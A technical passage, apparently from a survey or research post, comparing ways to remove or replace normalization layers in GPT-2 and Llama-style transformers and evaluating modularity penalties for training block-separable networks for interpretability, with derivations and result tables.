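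The team fine-tuned the four GPT-2 models with the hyperparameters of Baroni and colleagues. The gate fell between steps 25 and 100 for Small and between steps 50 and 700 for XL. One version kept the final LayerNorm, and the other removed every LayerNorm. The table compares their OpenWebText gaps with those of the layer-by-layer method. All gaps are relative to the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm.

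| GPT-2 model | Layer by layer | TaperNorm, final LayerNorm kept | TaperNorm, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
| Medium | +0.025 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| Large | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL | +0.025 | +0.035 | +0.051 |

TaperNorm did better on Small and Large and worse on XL, while on Medium the result depended on the final layer. These are single values without error bars, so differences of 0.01 may be noise. On the filtered Pile, TaperNorm had the lower loss for every size except XL with all layers removed, where the two methods were about equal.

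The XL models made with TaperNorm also didn't collapse on the unfiltered Pile. Their loss was 2.53 with the final LayerNorm and 2.65 without it, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned copy. Kanavalau and colleagues still call robustness to outliers and unfamiliar text an open question.

### Why the final normalization is different

The final normalization controls the size of the logits. While it is in place, lengthening the last residual vector can't change the loss. Without it, the logits are $z=W_Uh$, where $h$ is the last residual vector, and lengthening $h$ by a small fraction $\epsilon$ changes the loss by

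$$\epsilon\left(\sum_i p_i z_i-z_y\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $y$ is the correct token. If $z_y$ is the largest logit, with a lead of $m$ over the next one, the bracket is at most $-(1-p_y)\,m$. This is negative, so a longer vector always lowers the loss.

For logits of 3, 1 and 0, with the first token correct, the bracket is about −0.35. Making the vector 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.0035 without changing which token the model ranks first. Kanavalau and colleagues call this logit chasing. On tokens where the model is wrong, a longer vector usually raises the loss, so the overall pressure on the vector's length depends on how often the model is right. In their small models trained from scratch, the logits grew rapidly when nothing constrained them.

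They prevent this with another loss term, $\lambda(\sigma-s)^2$, applied to each token at the last layer. The target $s$ is fixed at the average standard deviation just before the gate starts to fall. Baroni and colleagues use a similar term, but its target $\hat\sigma$ can change. If every token's standard deviation doubles, $\hat\sigma$ doubles too, and the penalty remains zero. Their term keeps the tokens' standard deviations similar but lets the overall scale of the logits drift, which may account for part of the overconfidence in their models.

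Keeping only the final normalization could be a good compromise for someone separating a network into independent blocks. A GPT-2 Small with block-diagonal weights would then have one shared denominator per token instead of 25. Block $B$ could no longer affect any activation inside block $A$. It could still add its own contributions to the logits and rescale $A$'s, which changes how confident the model is in $A$'s answer. Eliminating this rescaling too requires removing every normalization layer and using a loss term to control the scale of the residual vector. That term links the blocks during training, because it depends on the length of the whole vector, but not afterward.

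### Removal outside the standard GPT-2 models

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed LayerNorm from a model that is the size of GPT-2 Small but has a different architecture. The model uses sparsemax instead of softmax, so many tokens get exactly zero attention, and its neurons use LeakyReLU, which is linear on each side of zero. Somani wanted to prove statements about parts of the model with a solver, a program that checks logical claims about exact arithmetic. LayerNorm's square root and division make this harder.

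Somani froze all 25 LayerNorm layers in sequence over 3,400 steps and trained for another 1,600, using 1.3 billion tokens in total. The loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. However, the experiment had no control model trained for the same 5,000 extra steps with LayerNorm. Such a model might have improved, in which case removing LayerNorm raised the loss by more than 0.0087. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, fell from 57.2 to 52.5, and Somani says the extra training may be partly responsible.

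After folding the frozen layers into the weights, Somani compared the folded and unfolded models. They seemed to disagree badly at first because the comparison used a 16-bit format, in which mathematically equal calculations can round differently. With folding in double precision and the comparison in single precision, the largest logit error was 0.00007, the top prediction was the same everywhere, and the loss differed by 0.00004.

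This model is also useful for studying separability, because its components cannot affect each other through a LayerNorm denominator. Somani examined how it chooses the closing quotation mark for a string. Zeroing two of the attention heads involved left 1,256 of 1,280 choices correct. The model therefore has a real backup route, since no shrinking denominator could have amplified the remaining signal. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only extracted circuit that made all 512 choices correctly on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads, so a model without normalization can still be thoroughly entangled through its weights.

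Larger and more recent architectures are a harder test of the method. Baroni and colleagues began removing LayerNorm from the Pythia models but ran out of time. They expect other model families to be fairly straightforward to support, though larger models would need training across several GPUs. When Baroni, Khara and colleagues presented the GPT-2 results at ICLR in April 2026, their slides listed generalization beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia as an open question, along with the causes of overconfidence and instability. Massive activations could make removal more difficult in models such as Llama, because a frozen scale approximates LayerNorm worst when a few tokens have much longer activation vectors than the rest.

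### Did the original model use its denominators?

Baroni and colleagues concluded in 2025 that LayerNorm doesn't play a large role in language modeling. The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can keep comparable performance without it. The experiments support only the narrower claim, because fine-tuning changes the weights. A low loss afterwards shows that GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm's denominators, but not that the original model made no use of them.

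There is good evidence that the original GPT-2 relied on its LayerNorm scales, since it breaks when they are all frozen and its confidence neurons work through the final denominator. The fine-tuned model has lost both the long first-token vectors and the use of its confidence neurons, so it differs from the original in more than its normalization layers. Heimersheim takes the small loss gap as evidence that researchers who freeze the scale when analysing an ordinary model probably aren't missing important behaviour. That may often be true, but the gap is an average over tokens and comes from a model that was fine-tuned to adjust to the change. Comparing runs of the original model with frozen and recomputed denominators would measure the effect more directly. Heimersheim also says it is unknown whether findings about an LN-free model carry over to the original.

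This uncertainty matters less to someone building a separated network, who can use the LN-free model. If the original model passed useful information through a denominator, fine-tuning can reroute it through the weights, where the graph shows it. This rerouting could create new connections between blocks, so any constraint that keeps the weights block-diagonal has to stay on while the normalization is being removed. None of the removal experiments described here used block-diagonal weights, so it is unknown how much removal would hurt performance under that constraint.

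### Drawing the graph of an LN-free model

A frozen LayerNorm still subtracts the mean, so the linear link this creates between the blocks remains, and folding still turns it into crossing edges. The frozen scales also change the size of the edges. In Somani's model, the scales rise from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.30 near the output, so dividing by them multiplies the early reading weights by about 32 and the late ones by about 3. In a single graph of the whole model, this alone would make the early layers dominate the n-cut of the reading edges. Calculating the n-cut layer by layer avoids this problem.

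Removing normalization creates a new problem for the graph. In a model with RMSNorm, rescaling a single dimension changes the function because it alters the denominator. Once every denominator is constant, each dimension can have its own scale. If we multiply everything written to dimension $j$ by 10 and divide every weight that reads from it by 10, the model computes exactly the same function. This rescaling would lower a modularity penalty on the reading weights wherever dimension $j$ carries crossing edges. Unfolded gains allow the same evasion, but here folding can't remove the compensating factor because it is in the writing weights.

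One remedy is to multiply each reading edge by the typical size of the dimension it reads from, and divide each writing edge by the typical size of the dimension it writes to, so that the rescaling cancels. The typical sizes are measured on a sample of text. Keeping the final normalization also rules out the exact version of the trick, because its denominator still depends on the size of every dimension.

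## Training without normalization, or with a separate normalization for each block

Training a model from scratch without the shared denominator avoids having to remove it later. If the weights are block-diagonal and no attention head spans two blocks, any replacement for the shared normalization is enough as long as it never combines dimensions from different blocks.

### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer in a transformer, including the final one, with a function they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

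$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i.$$

The tanh function is S-shaped: nearly linear around zero, and levelling off at −1 and 1. The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ work as in LayerNorm. The scale $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer. After training it is the same for every token, so each output depends only on the matching input:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i}{\partial x_j}=\delta_{ij}\,\gamma_i\,\alpha\left(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i)\right).$$

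This Jacobian is diagonal, so block-diagonal weights do separate the computation. With $\alpha=0.5$, gains of 1 and $x_A=(1,1)$, block $A$ receives $(0.46,\,0.46)$ whether $x_B$ is $(1,1)$, $(5,3)$ or zero. With RMSNorm, both of its entries were 1, 0.33 and 1.41 in these three cases.

All dimensions of a layer share $\alpha$, so its gradient sums over them during training. After training, $\alpha$ is fixed and doesn't link the blocks, but fine-tuning one block with $\alpha$ still trainable would change the others. Giving each block its own $\alpha$ avoids this. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability benchmark on toy language models, defines DyT with a separate $\alpha$ for every dimension.

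Zhu and colleagues arrived at tanh by plotting the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs in image and speech transformers. The points from any one token lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides them all by the same number. The line is flatter for tokens with larger values. In deeper layers, the points from many tokens form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them fall in its nearly linear middle, and LayerNorm squashes the rest.

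DyT reproduces this squashing, but a massive activation saturates only its own output, whereas in RMSNorm it shrinks every other dimension of the same vector.

The tanh proved essential. When Zhu and colleagues kept $\alpha$ but removed the tanh, two image models reached accuracies of 58.5% and 61.0% and then diverged. With the tanh, they finished at 80.3% and 82.5%. During training, $\alpha$ stayed close to the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it acts much like a frozen scale, except that it keeps adapting until training ends. The tanh squashes the unusually long vectors that a frozen scale handles badly.

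A final DyT layer also limits the logits. Apart from a fixed bias, a logit can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of the token's folded unembedding weights. This limit is never higher than the one LayerNorm imposes. A model with DyT should therefore be safe from the enormous losses that a few strange sequences caused in the LN-free GPT-2 XL.

### Results in language models

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of The Pile. The final training losses were 1.60, 1.54, 1.50 and 1.45 with DyT, and 1.59, 1.53, 1.50 and 1.45 with RMSNorm. At every size, DyT and RMSNorm had the same average score on 15 benchmark tasks to three decimals.

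To get these results, the team added a learned scalar after the embedding and searched for a good starting value of $\alpha$ by training each model on 30 billion tokens. The best value depended on width but hardly on depth. It was 1.0 for every layer at 1,024 dimensions, while at 8,192 dimensions it was 0.2 for the layers before attention and 0.05 for the others. It isn't clear whether the total width or the width of a block would determine the right value in a block-diagonal network.

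The largest models were also trained on little data for their size. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 200 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb for making the best use of compute is about 20. A small disadvantage of DyT could still appear in longer runs.

Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, followed the 20-token rule and got less favourable results at smaller sizes. Their Llama-style model with 374 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.299 with DyT and 3.216 with RMSNorm. At one billion parameters, the losses were 2.894 and 2.877. They also found that activations grew more with depth in the DyT model than in a model using their own method.

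The gap of 0.083 at the smaller size is weak evidence, because Byun and colleagues trained each model only once and DyT competes with the method they propose. They also chose each method's hyperparameters in a short run of the larger model and reused them for the smaller one, although the best starting $\alpha$ depends on width. After fine-tuning on 1,000 instruction examples, the larger DyT model had slightly lower perplexity than the RMSNorm model on both test sets (20.27 against 20.34 on web text), but lower average benchmark accuracy (43.9% against 44.5%). The evidence as a whole suggests that DyT with a tuned $\alpha$ performs slightly worse than normalization, and that the difference shrinks as models get larger.

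*SeeDNorm* (2025) points out one weakness, that saturated values pass back almost no gradient. If $\alpha x_i=5$, the slope of the tanh is 0.00018. A dimension that stays this large receives almost no gradient through the layers that take it as input, though gradients still reach it along the residual stream.

DyT also changes what a weight graph means. The gain comes after the tanh and folds into the next matrix as before, but $\alpha$ comes before the tanh and can't fold in the same way. Rotating the residual stream now changes the function, because tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so the graph is less arbitrary than an RMSNorm model's. If most values stay in the nearly linear middle of the curve, though, rotation changes the function only slightly. Multiplying everything written to the stream by $c$ and dividing every $\alpha$ by $c$ leaves the function exactly unchanged. Computing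 the n-cut separately for reading and writing matrices again prevents training from lowering the penalty through this rescaling alone.

### From RMSNorm to pointwise functions

Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, shows exactly what such functions leave out. The RMSNorm Jacobian, written in terms of the output $y$ without gains, is

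$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\sqrt d}{|x|}\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{y_iy_j}{d}\right).$$

The derivation of DyT makes two changes to this formula. It sets all the entries with $i\neq j$ to zero and replaces the length $|x|$ with a constant, $1/\alpha$. What remains is a separate equation for each dimension,

$$\frac{dy_i}{dx_i}=\alpha\sqrt d\left(1-\frac{y_i^2}{d}\right),$$

and its solution with $y_i(0)=0$ is $y_i=\sqrt d\,\tanh(\alpha x_i)$. This is DyT with the factor $\sqrt d$ in place of the gain. The terms that the derivation drops are the ones that couple blocks.

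Stollenwerk also gives a more direct route that works on the function itself. RMSNorm's output can be written as

$$y_i=\sqrt d\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{R_i+x_i^2}},$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of squares of all the other entries. Replacing $R_i$ with a learned constant gives a pointwise function that Stollenwerk calls DyISRU. In a simulation with 100 dimensions and one growing outlier, DyISRU matched RMSNorm's output for the outlier with an average error below 0.01, compared with 0.33 for DyT.

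A closer match to normalization doesn't seem to make a model train better, though. Stollenwerk ran no training experiments, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested the same function under the name isru. An image classifier using it reached 82.3% accuracy, the same as with LayerNorm, while the tanh version reached 82.6%. The best function in their search was the error function erf, another S-shaped curve, with 82.8%. They call the resulting layer Derf:

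$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x_i+s)+\beta_i.$$

The shift $s$ is one more learned constant per layer, so Derf separates blocks just as DyT does. Chen and colleagues tested it on only one language model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The validation loss on OpenWebText was 2.94 with both Derf and LayerNorm, and 2.97 with DyT. Derf's training loss was higher than LayerNorm's (2.970 against 2.948), as it was in all ten models they compared. They conclude that pointwise functions fit the training data less well but generalize better. That trade-off suits image classifiers, which are trained on the same pictures many times, but it may help less in a language model trained on most of its text only once.

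In their search, functions worked well if they were balanced around zero, bounded, monotonic and responsive to small inputs. Training diverged with a plain linear function, as in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, but clipping that function at −1 and 1 was enough to reach 82.3%. A clipped function would suit an analyst who wants a network to be exactly linear wherever no value hits the limits, but Chen and colleagues tried it only on images.

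### Replacements that restore the coupling

Some proposed successors to DyT compute a statistic over the whole vector again. Byun and colleagues control the growth of activations with a layer they call BHyT:

$$\mathrm{BHyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are fixed settings. The root mean square runs over all $d$ dimensions, so block $B$ can rescale $A$'s input just as it can with RMSNorm. With their example values $\lambda=1$ and $\kappa=10$, an entry of typical size enters the tanh at 0.1, where the function is almost a straight line. The layer is then close to RMSNorm with smaller gains. To save time, the layer before the MLP estimates its scale from the one measured before attention, which halves the number of measurements but keeps the link. BHyT had lower validation losses than RMSNorm, at 3.207 and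 2.802 for the two model sizes. Noupa Yongueng and Tembine (2025), in *Holonorm*, propose dividing $x$ by $1+|x|$, which also depends on every dimension.

Somani designed BandNorm to make networks easier for a solver to check. It subtracts the mean, separates positive from negative entries, and keeps the total of each group within a set range, without using square roots or division. Those totals run over the whole vector, so the blocks remain linked here too.

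The link may even be stronger than in RMSNorm. The usual projection lowers a total by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting any that would become negative to zero. Ignoring the centring, if the positive entries can total at most 4, and $x_A=(3,1)$ and $x_B=(2,0)$, then each positive entry loses 0.67 and $A$'s input is $(2.33,\,0.33)$. If $x_B$ grows to $(5,0)$, the amount subtracted rises to 2 and $A$'s input becomes $(1,0)$. The change in $x_B$ therefore changes the direction of $A$'s input and sets one of its entries to zero, which never happens with RMSNorm.

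BandNorm also trained poorly. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, it raised the loss on OpenWebText from 3.134 to 3.318, and Somani had found no replacement that trained better from scratch. It didn't reliably help the solver either. In one retrained small model, the solver couldn't settle half of the inputs, because a tiny change could move them from one linear piece of BandNorm to another. Somani switched to removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning.

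### Ending with a linear map

A pointwise function still leaves a nonlinearity at every read from the residual stream. An analyst who wants a linear map there can fade out the normalization during pre-training. Kanavalau and colleagues tried this with TaperNorm, their gated blend of normalization and a fixed map, on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories. The models had eight layers and between 1 and 30 million parameters. Normalization was fully active for the first 5% of training and then faded out. The team trained each configuration with six random seeds and reported these average validation losses:

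| Parameters | RMSNorm | TaperNorm, final RMSNorm kept | TaperNorm, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 (+1.5%) | 2.193 (+1.8%) |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 (+1.5%) | 1.787 (+1.8%) |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 (+1.5%) | 1.484 (+1.5%) |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 (+0.7%) | 1.287 (+0.8%) |

The 9-million average with all normalization removed excludes one seed with an unusually high loss. Keeping the final RMSNorm was more reliable across seeds, but that layer still lets each block rescale the others' contributions to the logits. A bounded pointwise function in its place could limit the logits without linking the blocks, but the experiments didn't test this combination.

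The loss curves with and without TaperNorm stayed close until near the end of training, when the gate approached zero. The blocks of a tapered network would therefore influence each other until the end of training, so their separation can be tested only once the gate is at zero. Kanavalau and colleagues say their results don't establish that the method works for deeper models or for pre-training with billions of parameters.

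$\sigma$Reparam controls the weights instead of the activations. It limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. After training, this limit is part of the weights, so the method adds neither a denominator nor an extra nonlinearity to the trained network. In the image experiments of Zhu and colleagues, $\sigma$Reparam came within 0.2 percentage points of LayerNorm on all four models, although DyT did better. Two other methods, Fixup and SkipInit, rely on carefully chosen initial weights and scored 5 to 12 points below LayerNorm. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare these methods on language models.

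### One denominator per block

The remaining option keeps RMSNorm but computes it separately for each block. If block $A$ has $d_A$ dimensions, it reads

$$\frac{x_A}{r_A},\qquad r_A=\sqrt{\frac{|x_A|^2}{d_A}+\varepsilon}.$$

Nothing in this formula depends on $x_B$. The Jacobian has a dense square for each block and zeros everywhere else, the same pattern as the weights. With block-diagonal weights, nothing in $B$ can therefore reach $A$'s part of the stream. If the final normalization also works by block, the logits are

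$$z=W_A\frac{x_A}{r_A}+W_B\frac{x_B}{r_B}.$$

Deleting $B$ removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Setting the block to zero is now equivalent to removing its dimensions from the code. A per-block LayerNorm would also work, because it subtracts each block's own mean and so creates no edges between blocks when folded. Normalization on a layer's output would have to use the same blocks.

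The shared version of RMSNorm contains one extra factor for each block. Ignoring $\varepsilon$,

$$\frac{x_A}{r}=\frac{r_A}{r}\cdot\frac{x_A}{r_A}.$$

For two blocks of equal width, the squares of these factors always add up to 2:

$$\left(\frac{r_A}{r}\right)^2+\left(\frac{r_B}{r}\right)^2=2.$$

The blocks therefore share a fixed total, so an increase in one leaves less for the rest. Per-block normalization sets both factors to 1. A strong response in one block can then no longer reduce another, and a confidence neuron in $B$ can no longer make an answer from $A$ less confident by increasing a shared denominator. Some increase in loss may be unavoidable, since separation is meant to remove this influence.

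Giving each block its own denominator has a second effect, which is easier to fix. It scales a nearly inactive block up to full size, whereas a shared denominator leaves the block nearly inactive. For example, if $x_A=(0.02,-0.01)$ and $x_B=(5,3)$, shared RMSNorm gives $A$ an input of about $(0.007,-0.003)$, while per-block RMSNorm with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ gives it about $(1.24,-0.62)$. In a block meant for a rare subject, this would amplify faint noise into a full-strength signal on ordinary text. A larger $\varepsilon$ prevents this. With $\varepsilon=1$, $A$'s input is about $(0.02,-0.01)$, while a block with a root mean square of 3 still has 95% of its standard size after normalization.

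The number of dimensions per block also matters. With one dimension per block, the formula becomes $x_i/\sqrt{x_i^2+\varepsilon}$, which is DyISRU apart from a constant factor. Per-block normalization therefore lies between pointwise functions and shared RMSNorm. In the image classifier of Chen and colleagues, isru and LayerNorm gave the same accuracy, which is mildly encouraging for per-block normalization.

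There is little direct evidence about normalizing each block separately. Zhu and colleagues mention that group normalization, which computes its statistics over groups of channels, became popular in convolutional networks. In current language models, QK-norm often works on one attention head at a time, so normalizing in groups is compatible with training at scale. But neither example shows how much performance a language model would lose if its whole residual stream were divided up. Measuring that loss would take four training runs, one for each combination of dense or block-diagonal weights with shared or per-block normalization. With fewer runs, it would be hard to separate the harm from removing weights from the harm from changing the denominator.

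Per-block normalization also requires fixed blocks, so it can't be used while training with a modularity penalty is still finding the best division. DyT doesn't depend on the division and has the strongest results at scale, so it is the better choice then. Another option is to start with shared RMSNorm and switch to per-block normalization once the division has settled. The switch would multiply $A$'s input by $r/r_A$, which varies from token to token, so the model would need more training afterwards.

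The table compares the options for a network with block-diagonal weights. It gives differences in loss relative to a normalized model of the same size, and a plus sign means a higher loss.

| Option | Coupling left between blocks | Nonlinearity left | Largest scale tested | Cost in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared LayerNorm or RMSNorm | At every normalization layer | Division | Current large models | 0 |
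| DyT | None | tanh in each dimension | 70 billion parameters | 0 to +0.01 (Zhu and colleagues); +0.02 to +0.08 (Byun and colleagues) |
| Derf | None | erf in each dimension | 124 million parameters | 0 in validation, +0.02 in training |
| $\sigma$Reparam | None | None | Large image transformer | No language-model figure |
| TaperNorm, final RMSNorm kept | At the output only | One division | 30 million parameters from scratch | +0.01 to +0.03 |
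| TaperNorm, all removed | None | None | 30 million parameters from scratch | +0.01 to +0.04 |
| BHyT | At every replaced layer | Division and tanh | 3 billion parameters | −0.01 to −0.08 |
| BandNorm | At every replaced layer | Piecewise linear | Size of GPT-2 Small | +0.18 |
| Per-block RMSNorm | None | Division within each block | Attention heads only, as QK-norm | Unknown |

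## Choosing and testing a modularity penalty for a transformer

A modularity penalty computed from the weights alone gives a block-diagonal network the same score whether its blocks share one RMSNorm or each have their own, but the blocks are independent only if each has its own. Anyone who trains with such a penalty therefore has to choose the penalty, decide how to handle the RMSNorm denominator it leaves out, and test whether the blocks separated.

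### Penalizing eigenvalues of the graph

In 2021, Filan and colleagues turned the n-cut into a training loss by penalizing eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D-A)$, where $A$ holds the edge weights and $D$ has the vertex degrees on its diagonal. Gradient descent can't lower the n-cut directly because it depends on a discrete division into groups. Eigenvalues have simple derivatives with respect to the weights, and penalizing them doesn't require choosing the groups in advance. If a graph has $k$ disconnected pieces, the Laplacian's $k$ smallest eigenvalues are zero, and a small $k$-th smallest eigenvalue means the graph nearly divides into $k$ groups.

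The penalty was tested on small perceptrons that classified handwritten digits, with ten training runs per condition. Pruning here means removing the smallest weights late in training.

| | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling the weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
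| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

These n-cuts use twelve groups, so dividing by twelve gives the chance of leaving a randomly chosen group when following one of its edges, picked in proportion to weight. That chance was 46% in the best case, so the groups in these networks were far from separate. The shuffled copies keep each layer's weights but rearrange them at random. Without pruning, the penalized networks had a higher n-cut than their shuffled copies, which suggests that the penalty mostly changed the sizes of the weights and did little to arrange them into groups.

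A method that takes less computation worked about as well. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied the weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6, and scaled up the other weights to compensate. In larger perceptrons with pruning, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, while test accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.3%. Neither method produced clusters in convolutional networks, and the team didn't test transformers. They dealt only with batch normalization, whose constants fold into the weights.

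They also found that a network can lower the penalty without changing the function it computes. With ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, the function stays the same if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number $c$ and its outgoing weights are divided by $c$. To prevent this, they rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a length of $\sqrt2$ after every gradient step and adjusted the outgoing weights to match. A SwiGLU neuron's up projection and output weights can be rescaled in the same way, so a penalty on a Llama-style model needs a similar correction.

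### Penalizing long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT. In a brain, long connections use up energy and space. BIMT gives each artificial neuron a position and charges each weight for the distance it spans:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$. The full version also penalizes biases. Every few hundred steps, the algorithm swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens their connections. When two outputs depended on separate pairs of inputs, the trained network split into two parallel modules, although nobody had told it how many to form.

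Most of the experiments used small perceptrons. The only transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer and 32 residual dimensions. It had to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new input. Applying BIMT to its linear layers raised the loss from 0.000072 to 0.00018. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) reports that BIMT made circuits sparser and faster to find, but it tested only a perceptron trained on handwritten digits.

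In a transformer with RMSNorm, the rescalings that lower the n-cut also lower the length penalty without removing any connection. Training can shrink the embedding and all the writing matrices together, or shrink the reading matrices and raise the gains. Dividing the penalty by the total weight of each folded matrix stops either rescaling from lowering it.

Swapping two residual dimensions requires swapping their entries in every matrix and gain vector at once. RMSNorm and LayerNorm allow this because neither denominator depends on the order of the dimensions.

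### Penalizing crossing weights directly

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, fix the clusters before training and measure how much of each matrix lies inside them:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

A matrix with no structure scores about $1/k$ with $k$ clusters, and a block-diagonal matrix scores 1. The training loss subtracts $\lambda C$ for each matrix, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Spectral clustering brought no lasting benefit over dividing the neurons into equal consecutive groups, presumably because training can move functions between neurons to fit the given clusters.

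Two epochs of fine-tuning raised Pythia-70m's score from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. Because $C$ uses squared weights, a high score can overstate how separate the clusters are. If the crossing and internal weights have similarly shaped distributions, a four-cluster score of 0.966 means crossing weights are about a ninth as large as internal ones. But there are three times as many of them, so they still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight, and the n-cut is about 1.0 out of a possible 4.

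Squaring also makes the penalty's push on a crossing weight proportional to the weight itself, so the push weakens as the weight shrinks, and the weight doesn't reach zero. Getting exact blocks requires setting the remaining crossing weights to zero and holding them there while training continues.

The team's strongest result on a transformer comes from a one-layer model with 128 residual dimensions and no normalization. It learned to add numbers modulo 113 while every component became completely clusterable. The list of hyperparameters shows that LayerNorm was switched off, a choice the team doesn't discuss in the paper. The language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70m, do contain LayerNorm, but the team clustered only their MLP matrices. The attention layers could still mix the clusters through their weights, and every LayerNorm could rescale the clusters.

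$C$ is still the most practical of these penalties for a transformer. It takes little compute, it has already worked on language models, and multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change it. Golechha and colleagues define it on the raw matrix, so training can still evade it through the gains. It should therefore act on the folded weights. BIMT suits small networks whose natural division is unknown. The eigenvalue penalty also finds its own groups, but it gave weaker results and was slower to compute. Filan and colleagues blame much of the slowness on a coding problem they noticed late.

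### A perfect score for joined blocks

Suppose training makes every folded matrix block-diagonal. The n-cut is then 0, $C$ is 1, and BIMT has no connections between blocks left to penalize. With a shared RMSNorm, block $A$ can still receive $(1,1)$ at one token and $(0.33,0.33)$ at another when $x_A$ is $(1,1)$ at both and only $x_B$ changes, from $(1,1)$ to $(5,3)$. None of the three penalties measures this threefold change.

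Training with a penalty might even increase the use of this route, because the penalty applies to every direct connection between blocks but not to the denominator. If block $A$ works better with information about how active block $B$ is, the penalty favors sending that information through the length of $x_B$ rather than through a direct connection. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 show that a model can learn to control its predictions through the denominator even without a penalty. Nobody has measured whether a penalty increases the effect.

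A mismatch between structure and function can also arise without normalization. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Béna and Goodman in which very sparse connections between modules did not always make the modules functionally separate. Even when a weight-based score guides training, a separate test of what the blocks do is still necessary.

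### Ways to account for the denominator

Most of the remedies below are derived from the formula for the normalization denominator, and none of the published experiments described here tested them together with a modularity penalty. Only the remedy in the last row changes the architecture.

| Remedy | Cost | What it leaves open | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the coupling beside the score | Forward passes on sample text | The blocks stay coupled | Derivation |
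| Add normalization vertices to the graph | $d$ edges per shared norm | How heavy the edges should be | Derivation |
| Weight edges by average Jacobians | Forward passes on sample text | Large changes such as deletion | Derivation; Lange and colleagues use Jacobians in perceptrons |
| Penalize variation in length | An extra loss term and less freedom for the blocks | Deletion, until the scale is frozen | Derivation; Baroni and colleagues used a similar term to remove LayerNorm |
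| Use an LN-free, pointwise or per-block design | Retraining and possibly a higher loss | Attention and the output | Experiments with dense weights; per-block version untested |

Researchers should at least report the coupling alongside the n-cut. They can give the distribution of each block's share of the squared length, and the factor by which deleting the block would enlarge the other blocks' inputs. For example, "n-cut 0, deletion factor 1.05 at the median token and 3.2 at the 99th percentile" would show coupling that the n-cut alone misses.

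**A normalization vertex** for each normalization layer, with an edge to every residual dimension, adds the missing dependence to the graph. GPT-2 Small would need 19,200 such edges, whereas joining every pair of dimensions at each norm would take over 7 million. Suppose each of two blocks has internal edges of total weight 10, and the normalization vertex has edges of total weight 1 to each block. The vertex has to belong to one of the blocks, so its edges to the other cross the boundary, and the n-cut is $1/23+1/21$, or 0.09. With per-block normalization, each block has its own vertex and no edge crosses, so the n-cut returns to 0 and the graph distinguishes the two designs.

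The weights of the new edges are harder to justify. If they are constants, a network can lower its score by enlarging all its other weights, so the new edges should scale with the matrices that read from the norm. They also have to represent influence in both directions. A block with a small share of the squared length hardly changes the denominator, but the denominator still rescales everything the block reads. Weighting the block's edges only by that share would therefore make it look independent even though other blocks affect the scale of its input. Adding these edges works better for describing a trained network than for training one, because no change to the weights can remove them.

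**Jacobian edges** replace this convention with a measurement. For RMSNorm without gains, the absolute values of the entries that link blocks $A$ and $B$ add up to

$$\frac{2}{r}\Big(\sum_{i\in A}|u_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_{j\in B}|u_j|\Big),\qquad u=\frac{x}{|x|},$$

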